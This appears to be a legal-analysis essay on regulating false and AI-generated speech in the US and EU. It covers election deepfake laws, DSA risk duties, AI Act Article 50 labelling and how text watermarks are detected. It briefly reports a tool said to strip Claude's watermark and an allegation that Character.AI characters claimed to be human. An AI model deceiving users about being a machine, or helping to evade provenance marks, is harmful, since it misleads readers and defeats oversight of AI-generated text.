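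No opinion in *United States v. Alvarez* had a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, held that falsity alone does not take a statement outside the First Amendment, and he applied the strictest test. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's respect for the medal. Public ridicule had already countered his lie, and an online list of recipients would expose other liars. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a milder test and reached the same result. He noted that older laws against lying, such as those on fraud and perjury, are usually limited to lies that cause a specific harm, and thought Congress could have drafted this law as narrowly.

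The First Amendment may not protect lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Minnesota had passed its own law on election deepfakes in 2023.

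| Law | Who must comply | What it does | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes the content | Bans deceptive audio and video of candidates, officials or voting equipment that is likely to do electoral harm; any recipient may sue | Struck down in August 2025 under strict scrutiny |
| California AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Makes them remove or label election deepfakes that people report | Struck down in August 2025 under Section 230 |
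| Minnesota § 609.771 | Anyone who shares the content knowingly or recklessly | Makes it a crime to share a deepfake before an election in order to influence the result | In force; no ruling yet on the First Amendment |

AB 2839 covered content that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the law discriminated in three ways. It applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It discriminated by viewpoint, punishing deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not those that flattered one. It also let broadcasters, and candidates who posted deepfakes of themselves, avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer.

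California compared AB 2839 to laws on defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that defamation law compensates people whom a falsehood has injured, while AB 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm and let almost anyone sue. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie.

Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that political deepfakes threaten it, citing the 2024 robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. But California lost because it had the burden of proof and, Mendez found, had not shown that less restrictive alternatives were inadequate. Its expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, while the challengers' expert pointed to fact-checking by Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced correction system, and by Grok.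 Grok's reliability as a fact-checker is questionable, given the Hamburg order over its false claim about Campact.

Mendez also suggested narrower laws. One would cover only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation. Another would cover demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. A third would let only injured candidates sue. He rejected the compulsory disclaimer for satire because it would "kill the joke".

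AB 2655, the platform law, failed on different grounds. Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, reported that Mendez struck it down, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says he relied on Section 230. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. As of August, the institute's case page listed no ruling. Its summary of the challengers' brief discusses only AB 2655. If the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, rules on that law under Section 230 alone, it will not address the First Amendment.

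Minnesota's deepfake law is harder to challenge, partly because it puts fewer people at risk of prosecution. X Corp. sued in 2025. The judge paused X's constitutional claims because Kohls already had a similar case on appeal, and let the company argue Section 230 first (internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino denied X's request for an early ruling in its favor because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*). FindLaw explains that prosecutors could charge the users who share deepfakes, and that X was unlikely to share them recklessly itself.

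The Eighth Circuit's February 2026 ruling in the suit by Kohls and the legislator Mary Franson was about delay, not the merits. The Minnesota law requires intent, so it is closer than AB 2839 to the old laws on lying. But it does not require that the deepfake deceive any voter, so a court that followed Mendez would probably strike it down.

### False news and the ban on RT

European judges do not automatically let governments punish falsehoods either. On the day before the first round of Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, and again on polling day, a lawyer named Sergey Salov handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died. A court gave him a suspended five-year sentence for interfering with people's right to vote. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated Article 10. Salov had not written the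 story and doubted whether it was true. The judges held that people may discuss information even when they strongly suspect it is false.

Organised state propaganda received much less protection. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, banned the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik by cable, satellite or internet. RT France, a Paris company with a French broadcasting licence, asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the ban. In *RT France v. Council* (July 2022), the court applied the test in Article 52 of the Charter.

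1. Legal basis. The EU treaties allow sanctions of this kind, and the court thought that a channel funded by the Russian state could have foreseen them if it supported the war.
2. Essence of the right. The ban was temporary and reversible, and RT France's staff could still carry out research and interviews in the EU.
3. Aim. The Council wanted to protect public order and security from a propaganda campaign, and to press Russia to end the war.
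4. Suitability. Taking the channels off the air stopped that propaganda from reaching viewers through them.
5. Necessity. RT France suggested milder measures, such as a warning banner or a ban on certain programmes. The court held that these would not work as well, particularly for a channel that broadcasts news around the clock.
6. Balance. The judges reviewed examples of RT France's coverage, concluded that it had supported the invasion without serious balance, and held that the public interest outweighed the company's.

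The court inferred the danger from the channel's content, its owner and the war, without requiring the Council to show how many viewers had believed the channel or changed their minds. On Alexy's scale, silencing a broadcaster is a serious interference and the threat during an invasion is equally serious (both 4), so the result is a tie and the ban stands. This reasoning has weakened because the Council has repeatedly extended the ban, which is harder to call temporary after several years.

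An American duty to reduce disinformation would almost certainly fail under *Lamont*, in which the Supreme Court held that even requiring people to return a postcard to receive foreign propaganda was too great a burden.

The ban may also affect chatbots, because it forbids businesses to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to distributing the banned channels' content. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots and found that about 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. It remains unsettled whether an answer that reproduces or links to a banned article breaks the ban, though summarising one to rebut it seems harmless.

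### The duty to assess and reduce risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require companies that run large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that arise from their services, though the DSA does not make disinformation itself illegal. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Companies must assess the risks at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health and children. They must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, and consider how those measures affect fundamental rights, including expression. An independent auditor audits their compliance every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

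The law thus leaves the company to choose the measures, and the Commission judges whether they were good enough. In December 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over election risks, after Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election. A preliminary finding on scam advertisements shows more clearly how officials apply the duty. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published by the European Commission on 3 December, accuses the company of failing both to assess the risk and to reduce it. Meta allegedly did not assess scammers' repeated tactics, including AI-generated videos of public figures who appear to recommend an investment, and did not improve its measures, although the risk stayed much the same through four annual reports. The Commission suggests remedies, such as verifying who buys advertisements,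 and Meta can now reply.

Scams are illegal, so the Commission could object to Meta's results without deciding which opinions people should see. Child abuse images are just as clearly illegal. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that if officials cannot enforce the duty against the images Grok produced, they can hardly be expected to enforce it against more contested content.

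Platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers agreed to the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. Signatories promise, for example, to stop funding disinformation through advertising, label political advertisements, act against fake accounts and give researchers data. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), with effect from 1 July. Signing is voluntary, and X left in 2023. But a company that keeps the code's promises has good evidence that it is reducing risk. If a company refuses to take part without explanation, a recital of the DSA lets the Commission count that against it.

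In the United States, a duty like Article 34 would face strict scrutiny if it concerned lawful content. The closest example is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online services to report on whether each feature could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on controversial speech and then act on those opinions as censors for the state. The judges thought California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated parents instead.

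### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive any DSA designation (Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI must meet the extra duties from January 2027. Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot in Bing were already covered because they are part of search engines that the Commission designated in 2023. In 2024 the Commission asked both companies how they dealt with the risk that generative AI would mislead voters.

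*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains why the EU classified ChatGPT as a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT has been able to search the web since 2023. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of its search function, far above the threshold for designation. The other available category, very large online platform, suits companies that store and publish what users post. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the platform label might have implied that a model's output is someone else's content, which OpenAI could have used as a defense against liability. The Munich judges refused Google a similar defense for AI Overviews.

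The search label leaves it unclear whether the DSA covers the ordinary chat function. In Stan's example, a request for the names of local candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways the DSA could cover such conversations. Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", which may include the chat function. OpenAI must also assess how its service selects, ranks and cites sources, which depends on the same model. OpenAI would be unwise to exclude the chat function from its first risk assessment, because a user who asks about polling hours does not know or care whether the model searched the web before answering.

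### The fine on X and the duty to report

In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X. The decision concerned transparency and did not require X to remove any false content. X had sold its blue "verified" badge to users without meaningfully checking who they were, which the Commission treated as deceptive design. Its public archive of advertisements lacked required information, and it had obstructed researchers seeking public data. The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* quotes US Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling the decision "censoring Americans".

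X has asked the General Court to annul the fine. The case was still pending in late September 2026, when the US Justice Department applied to support the company (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission had accepted X's proposals to correct the breaches in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

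Rubio's criticism fits the facts poorly, but reporting duties can raise First Amendment problems in American courts. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the law probably failed strict scrutiny because it made companies state their views on contested subjects. A requirement to archive advertisements covers only facts about paid messages, so it would be more likely to survive a challenge in an American court.

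### A limit of one false answer in a hundred

Suppose a legislature requires that, in the two months before an election, chatbots give false answers to no more than 1% of questions about when, where and how to vote. Tests find that one popular chatbot answers 4% of these questions falsely. If users ask it 5 million of them, it gives 200,000 false answers, while the limit allows 50,000.

The company can improve the model, or it can add a filter that withholds doubtful answers. If one in eight withheld answers would have been false, a filter that stops 150,000 false answers also stops 1,050,000 true ones. The company could also meet the limit by refusing every question about voting, unless the law counted refusals separately.

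An American judge would first ask whether the answers are speech. If she assumes that they are, the state cannot rely on the remark in *Mansky* about messages intended to mislead, because a model's mistakes are not intentional. The limit applies to a single subject, so it is content-based and faces strict scrutiny. But the state has some advantages that California lacked in *Kohls*. Polling dates are matters of record, Mendez himself suggested a law about the time and place of voting, and the rule is viewpoint-neutral, which mattered to Kagan in *Chiles*.

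The state would need four kinds of evidence. The first is a recent measurement of errors. In an early 2024 test by the AI Democracy Projects, election officials and other experts judged about half of the answers from five models inaccurate, but models have improved so much that a court should give that figure little weight. The second is proof that voters believe the false answers and lose their votes as a result, because *Brown* requires more than a correlation. The third, and the hardest, is evidence that milder measures have failed. Such measures include publishing an official data feed for chatbots, requiring a link to the election office, and penalising only companies that ignore reports of an error. The fourth is a reason for choosing 1% rather than 2%.

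Few legislatures could supply all this before the first election under the law, so courts would probably strike down the limit. A duty to correct a reported mistake about a polling place within a day would be much more likely to survive, since a company that leaves the mistake uncorrected knows it is misleading people.

A European judge would accept that the limit has a legal basis, because it is clear, and that its aim is legitimate, because the Convention separately guarantees free elections. She would also consider a compulsory link, but would ask only whether it works as well as the limit. If tests show that chatbots with a link still mislead 2.5% of users, the link is milder but less effective, and the limit passes that step.

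The balance then depends on the withheld answers. Losing more than a million true answers might be a moderate interference (2), and losing a vote is a serious harm (4). If the evidence that people lose votes is plausible (½), W is 2 ÷ (4 × ½), or 1, and the tie goes to the legislature. If the chatbot sends each user whose answer it withholds to the official page, the interference becomes light (1), W falls to 0.5, and the limit is easily justified. If the evidence is merely not evidently false (¼), W is 2 and the limit fails. The judge would therefore want the legislature's own study of the problem, an explanation of the number, and a safeguard for true answers like the one that saved the copyright rule in *Poland*.

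The law also has to specify how inspectors will measure the rate of false answers. If they ask 1,000 questions of a chatbot whose true rate is exactly 1%, chance alone will produce more than the expected 10 false answers about four times in ten. With 10,000 questions, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. Unless the law sets a minimum sample size and a tolerance, a company could be found in violation by chance.

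The DSA sets no numerical target for reducing disinformation. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that companies base AI answers about voting on reliable sources, such as election authorities. OpenAI could set its own target of 1% to reduce risk. That target would become binding if the Commission accepted it as a formal commitment to settle a case.

### Whether risk duties remove lawful speech

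The main objection to risk duties is that companies will remove too much to avoid fines. The law defines illegal content, but "negative effects on civic discourse" could describe almost any angry argument. The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee makes this objection in a report described in *The First Amendment and Global Online Speech* (Roberts, 2026). The majority accuses EU regulators of using the DSA against political speech that is neither harmful nor illegal, and says that the disinformation code is mandatory in practice and that platforms apply the resulting rules worldwide. Roberts notes the political theatre but thinks the concerns deserve examination.

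Critics can point to a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk of his duty to reduce the spread of harmful content and mentioned the Commission's open investigations. An American judge would have recognised the letter as the kind of threat at issue in *Vullo*. The Commission said that Breton had not cleared it with his colleagues.

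Defenders of the DSA reply that its duties are procedural, a view that The Regulatory Review reports and supports with the example of the X fine. The law also protects users against excessive removal by requiring platforms to give reasons for removing a post and to let the user appeal. Removing too much is also a risk under Article 34, because expression is one of the rights that the company must consider.

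The reply is convincing for the X fine and less so for the duty to reduce risk. To decide whether a company's measures were "effective", the Commission has to look at what stayed online. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) goes further and argues that EU technology law uses the language of rights but mainly manages risk and preserves stability. If that is correct, Article 35's reference to expression will have little effect unless courts enforce it. No court has yet decided how much weight a company must give to expression when it reduces an election risk.

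Studies of older removal laws have found both benefits and signs of excessive removal. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz examined Germany's 2017 law on social networks and found that posts became less hateful, and that anti-refugee crimes fell slightly in areas where people had used far-right social media more. A 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield of American copyright notices, which platforms must act on to keep their legal immunity, found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, checked deleted comments from Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden, and judged that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were lawful. But platforms and page owners may delete lawful comments under their own rules, such as those against spam and abuse, so the study could not tell how many would have stayed up without a legal duty.

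None of these studies measures the effect of Articles 34 and 35, and a fair test would need to compare similar services with and without the duty. Researchers also cannot count the answers that a chatbot never gives. Companies sometimes withhold answers voluntarily, too. Before the 2024 elections, Google restricted its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about candidates and voting and sent users to its search engine instead, including in the United States, where no law required it.

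## What the AI Act's transparency rules require

The AI Act does not require a chatbot's answers to be true. Article 50 instead requires companies to let people know when they are dealing with a machine, or looking at something a machine made. One of its duties concerns systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. The others apply to speech:

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions | Applies from |
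|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | Cases where it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Add a machine-readable mark to output | Provider | Standard editing; output that does not substantially alter what the user put in | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | Personal use; a lighter rule for art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
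| Disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Personal use; text that a person has reviewed and someone takes editorial responsibility for | 2 August 2026 |

The law also exempts most uses it authorises for fighting crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret each duty in detail. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national regulators will rely on them.

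### Telling people they are talking to a machine

A provider must design any AI system that exchanges messages with people so that they learn it is an AI by the start of the exchange. This rule covers chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps and bots on social networks. It does not cover spam filters or tools that draft replies for customer service workers to check and send. The provider may leave out the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI.

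AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, must also name the person they act for. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table has to disclose that it is an AI and say who wants the table. The law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026) warns that a line in the terms of service or a label such as "assistant" will not be enough.

If children are likely to use a system, they must be able to understand the notice. The Commission also expects providers to inform users consistently, not just once. Megan Garcia alleged that Character.AI's characters insisted they were real people. A provider whose characters did this would struggle to show that it had complied, even with a notice on its opening screen.

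### Marking what the model produces

A provider whose system generates or alters images, sound, video or text must add a machine-readable mark showing that the output is artificial. The public does not normally see this mark. It must be reliable, hard to remove and compatible with other companies' tools, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the technology. The requirement also applies to open-source systems.

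The exception for standard editing covers spelling and grammar correction. According to Faegre Drinker, the final guidelines extended it to translation, while summaries and substantial rewrites still need a mark. The guidelines also let providers omit marks in closed business settings with safeguards against leaks. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* lists further exceptions for short captions, interface labels and source code.

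### Labelling deepfakes and published text

The labelling duties fall on deployers, and people must be able to see or hear the label. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Faegre Drinker reports that the Commission counts de-aged actors as deepfakes, along with advertisements that make a product look different from reality.

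The exemption for personal use also covers deepfakes, even those posted on social media, but it ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity. A Parisian who made videos like Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris as a hobby would not have to label them, but would if the channel provided an income.

Satire, fiction and art still need a label, but it must not spoil the work. The code of practice that supplements Article 50 lets a gallery put the label on a leaflet or entrance ticket, and a film-maker put it in the credits. Judge Mendez objected that California's compulsory disclaimer spoils satire. That objection is weaker here, but it still applies to a short online parody, which has no credits and needs a label that viewers can notice without clicking on anything.

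The rule for text is much narrower. It applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover novels, advertising copy or a private answer to one user. It also does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an unlabelled article that a model wrote entirely, once a named editor approves it (Stan, 2026, *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*). A cursory review is not enough, according to Faegre Drinker, but the code does not require publishers to record each review, so a regulator would find it hard to prove that nobody had read an article properly.

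This exception makes the rule easier to defend as a limit on the press, because editors keep control of how they describe their own work and readers have someone to hold responsible for errors.

### Dates and fines

Companies do not have to mark or label images, audio and video that they generated before 2 August 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the date of publication counts, so an article that a model wrote in July and a website published in August needed a label unless an editor had taken responsibility for it. The grace period for marking by older systems ended on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

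The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban on nudification tools. National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50, and the AI Office enforces it for the systems it supervises.

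### The code of practice

The Act gives little detail on how to mark or label AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) provides it. Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted the code, with Kalina Bontcheva leading the work on marking and Anja Bechmann leading the work on labelling. They held three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, and published the code on 10 June 2026.

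Providers who sign promise to mark images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A chat reply cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories must also offer free tools to detect their marks, and by 2 February 2027 they must make it possible to find the right detector without trying every company's. Deployers who sign must use a label built around the letters "AI", and the Commission offers free icons. In its user tests, designs with an explicit word such as "modified" were the clearest.

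About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, the maker of Grok.

Signing the code is voluntary and adds no legal duties. A signatory can use the code to show any national regulator in the EU how it complies, because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have assessed the code as adequate. A company that doesn't sign has to prove that its own methods meet the law. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that such a company may have to compare its methods with the code and answer more requests for information. Signing does not guarantee compliance, since the code says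 adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A watermark changes how the software makes that draw. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" could come next.

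Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. SynthID-Text uses the last few tokens and a secret key to give each candidate a score, here 0 or 1, that looks random to anyone without the key. The software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if the scores are equal.

- If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast". Its chance rises to 1 − 0.6², or 64%.
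- If the scores are reversed, "grey" wins only if both draws are "grey". Its chance falls to 0.4², or 16%.

The two cases are equally likely and average 40%, so over many different sentences the model uses "grey" as often as before. The published system runs the contest 30 times for each token, with new scores each time.

The detector needs the text and the key. It recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce. In unmarked text the average is about 0.5. In the example it is 0.62, because the two draws differ 48% of the time, and the higher of two random scores averages 0.75. With 200 tokens and one contest per token, about one in 3,000 unmarked texts would average 0.62 or higher.

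That calculation assumes that every choice is as open as the one between "grey" and "overcast", but often only one token is right. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model has to write "Mathematica", so both draws are the same and the score provides no evidence either way. If a quarter of the choices are open and the rest are fixed, the average falls to 0.53, which unmarked text of 200 tokens reaches about one time in five. Detection would need 3,200 tokens to be as reliable as before. More contests per token improve these figures, but factual text and computer code will always carry a weaker signal than an essay of the same length.

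The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. Its drafters judged this to be the shortest text that current methods can mark with even basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall. The code sets no maximum error rate. It accepts that the mark may be unreliable in longer chat text and, while it is, lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

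Anthropic says that even a clear result from its detector shows only that Claude was probably involved, and that the detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The detector also cannot recognise text from other companies' models, and a complete rewrite removes the mark.

### Does the watermark change an author's words?

In *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer Gruber (2026) objects to watermarking on the grounds that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He wants a model to choose the best word every time, and thinks giving up any quality for a hidden signal is unacceptable.

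Gruber describes a system that favours words on a secret "green" list, which resembles a method that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023. That method raises the probability of the listed words and can make the text worse. SynthID-Text can also favour a word in a particular sentence, as in the jump from 40% to 64%, but the preference disappears on average. Without a watermark, the software would still have drawn the word at random and might have picked "grey" anyway, so the user gets a different draw from the same probabilities.

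Google DeepMind compared ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with a watermark and some without, and found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side found none either. These tests measure what readers notice on average, so they cannot rule out an occasional worse word that matters to a careful writer. Article 50 does not stop the writer from replacing that word.

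### Does it mark too much?

Stan also complains that Anthropic marks text Claude has only proofread, although the law exempts such text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same concern about press releases that people write and Claude tidies up. Some novelists fear that a mark would ruin their reputation.

The complaint is weak for proofreading. The watermark can attach only to words the model chooses, and Anthropic says correcting a few commas and spellings may leave too little of the watermark for the detector to find. The complaint is stronger for translation, where Claude chooses every word. Anthropic marks translations, so someone who writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it into English publishes marked text, even though the Commission says translations need no mark.

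Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, answers that the Act neither requires nor forbids a mark in such cases. She also blames the damage to reputations on people who misread the mark as proof of authorship. The code's drafters had tried to limit such misreadings by allowing companies to restrict unreliable text detectors and to report what proportion of a text their model produced. They also wrote that the visible labels show that a text has an artificial origin, not whether people can trust it.

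### The proportionality test

Under Article 52 of the Charter, a court would first have to decide whether the EU is responsible for the extra marks. A company's voluntary decision to mark translations is not an act of the state. But in *Poland*, the copyright case, the Court of Justice held the legislature responsible for upload filters because platforms had no other practical way to comply, and an author could argue that the same applies here. The machine-learning researcher Raschka notes that this kind of watermark is applied while the model generates text and needs no retraining, so a company could in principle switch it off for a translation. But the company would have to recognise exempt requests reliably, and a mistake could lead to a fine.

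The marking duty has a clear legal basis, and it leaves the essence of free expression intact because it does not ban any statement. Its aims, which include preventing deception and fraud, are legitimate. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. A mark that did would interfere with free expression much more seriously, because people could no longer use AI to publish anonymously.

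Suitability is harder to show for text than for images. A propagandist can paraphrase the output or use a model without a watermark. The developer Guillaume Meyer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's mark. Edwards expects ordinary people to accept marks and unscrupulous people to evade them. OpenAI supports the code but concedes in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that people can remove metadata and that watermarks can degrade. If companies restrict their text detectors to experts, ordinary readers cannot check an article themselves. But the duty only has to help achieve its aim, and a mark that lets fact-checkers trace carelessly mass-produced text probably does.

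A challenger to the marking requirement would also have to propose a milder measure that works as well. Visible labels alone depend on the publisher's honesty. Software that looks for typical features of AI writing needs no mark, but the drafters did not consider it mature enough. A company could store every output and compare suspicious texts with its records. This would not change the wording, but it would intrude more on users' privacy.

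On Alexy's scale, an invisible mark that restricts nobody is a light interference (1). If mass deception by unmarked text is a moderate harm (2) and the evidence for it is plausible (½), the interference's relative weight, W, is 1 ÷ (2 × ½) = 1, and the legislature prevails because the two sides are equal. If the evidence is only not evidently false (¼), W is 2 and the duty fails for text. Criminals already use realistic images and voices for fraud, so the harm there is serious (4), and W is at most 0.5 if the evidence is at least plausible. A court would therefore probably uphold the duty as a whole, though the part covering text is the most vulnerable.

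The result also depends on what others do with the marks. Edwards worries that platforms will treat a mark, or its absence, as a sign that a post is deceptive. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform was yet filtering posts by watermark. If platforms began to hide marked text, the Polish author's translation would reach fewer readers. That would make the interference moderate (2), and on plausible evidence W would rise to 2.

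## How American courts judge compelled labels and disclosures

Article 50 makes companies add statements, such as notices or marks, and American judges call that compelled speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past gifts had reached the charities. The figures would have been true, but the justices saw no constitutional difference between forcing people to speak and forcing them to be silent. A law that requires a statement dictates what is said, so it is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny unless an exception applies. The most important exception for AI companies is for commercial speech.

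### The sequence of tests

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about his own offer.

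A court that reviews a label or report now works through four questions.

1. Does the law make someone say something? If it does, strict scrutiny is the starting point.
2. Is the required statement commercial speech? The core example is an offer to sell something. In doubtful cases, judges consider whether the statement is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. If it is not commercial, strict scrutiny applies.
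3. Is the statement purely factual and uncontroversial, and does it concern the company's own goods or services? If so, the *Zauderer* test applies. The duty must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.
4. If the statement is commercial but fails the third question, does the law satisfy *Central Hudson* (1980)? This is the intermediate scrutiny that courts apply to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

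*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made compelled disclosures harder for governments to defend. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* standard because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose in their advertisements that they had no licence. Although this disclosure concerned the centres themselves, the Court found it too burdensome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement beside it, in as many as 13 languages.

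Lower courts disagree about what makes a fact controversial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed radiation guidelines. The court reasoned that the warning did not make shops take sides in a political dispute. Later rulings struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disputed the risk.

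Judges also disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches. Many courts apply it to any factual disclosure about a product, including labels showing where meat comes from. A minority view limits it to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. AEI supports this view, stressing that the original case was about deception over lawyers' fees, and Justice Clarence Thomas has said he is willing to reconsider the decision. If the Supreme Court agreed with him, laws that now pass the third question would have to satisfy *Central Hudson*, which requires the government to have real evidence.

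### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, shows how a required report can fall outside the exception. It required social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to report to the state's attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether its terms of service defined six categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled substances. It also had to describe its policies on them and count the posts it had flagged and acted on. A company that omitted or misrepresented information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that companies only had to identify policies they already had.

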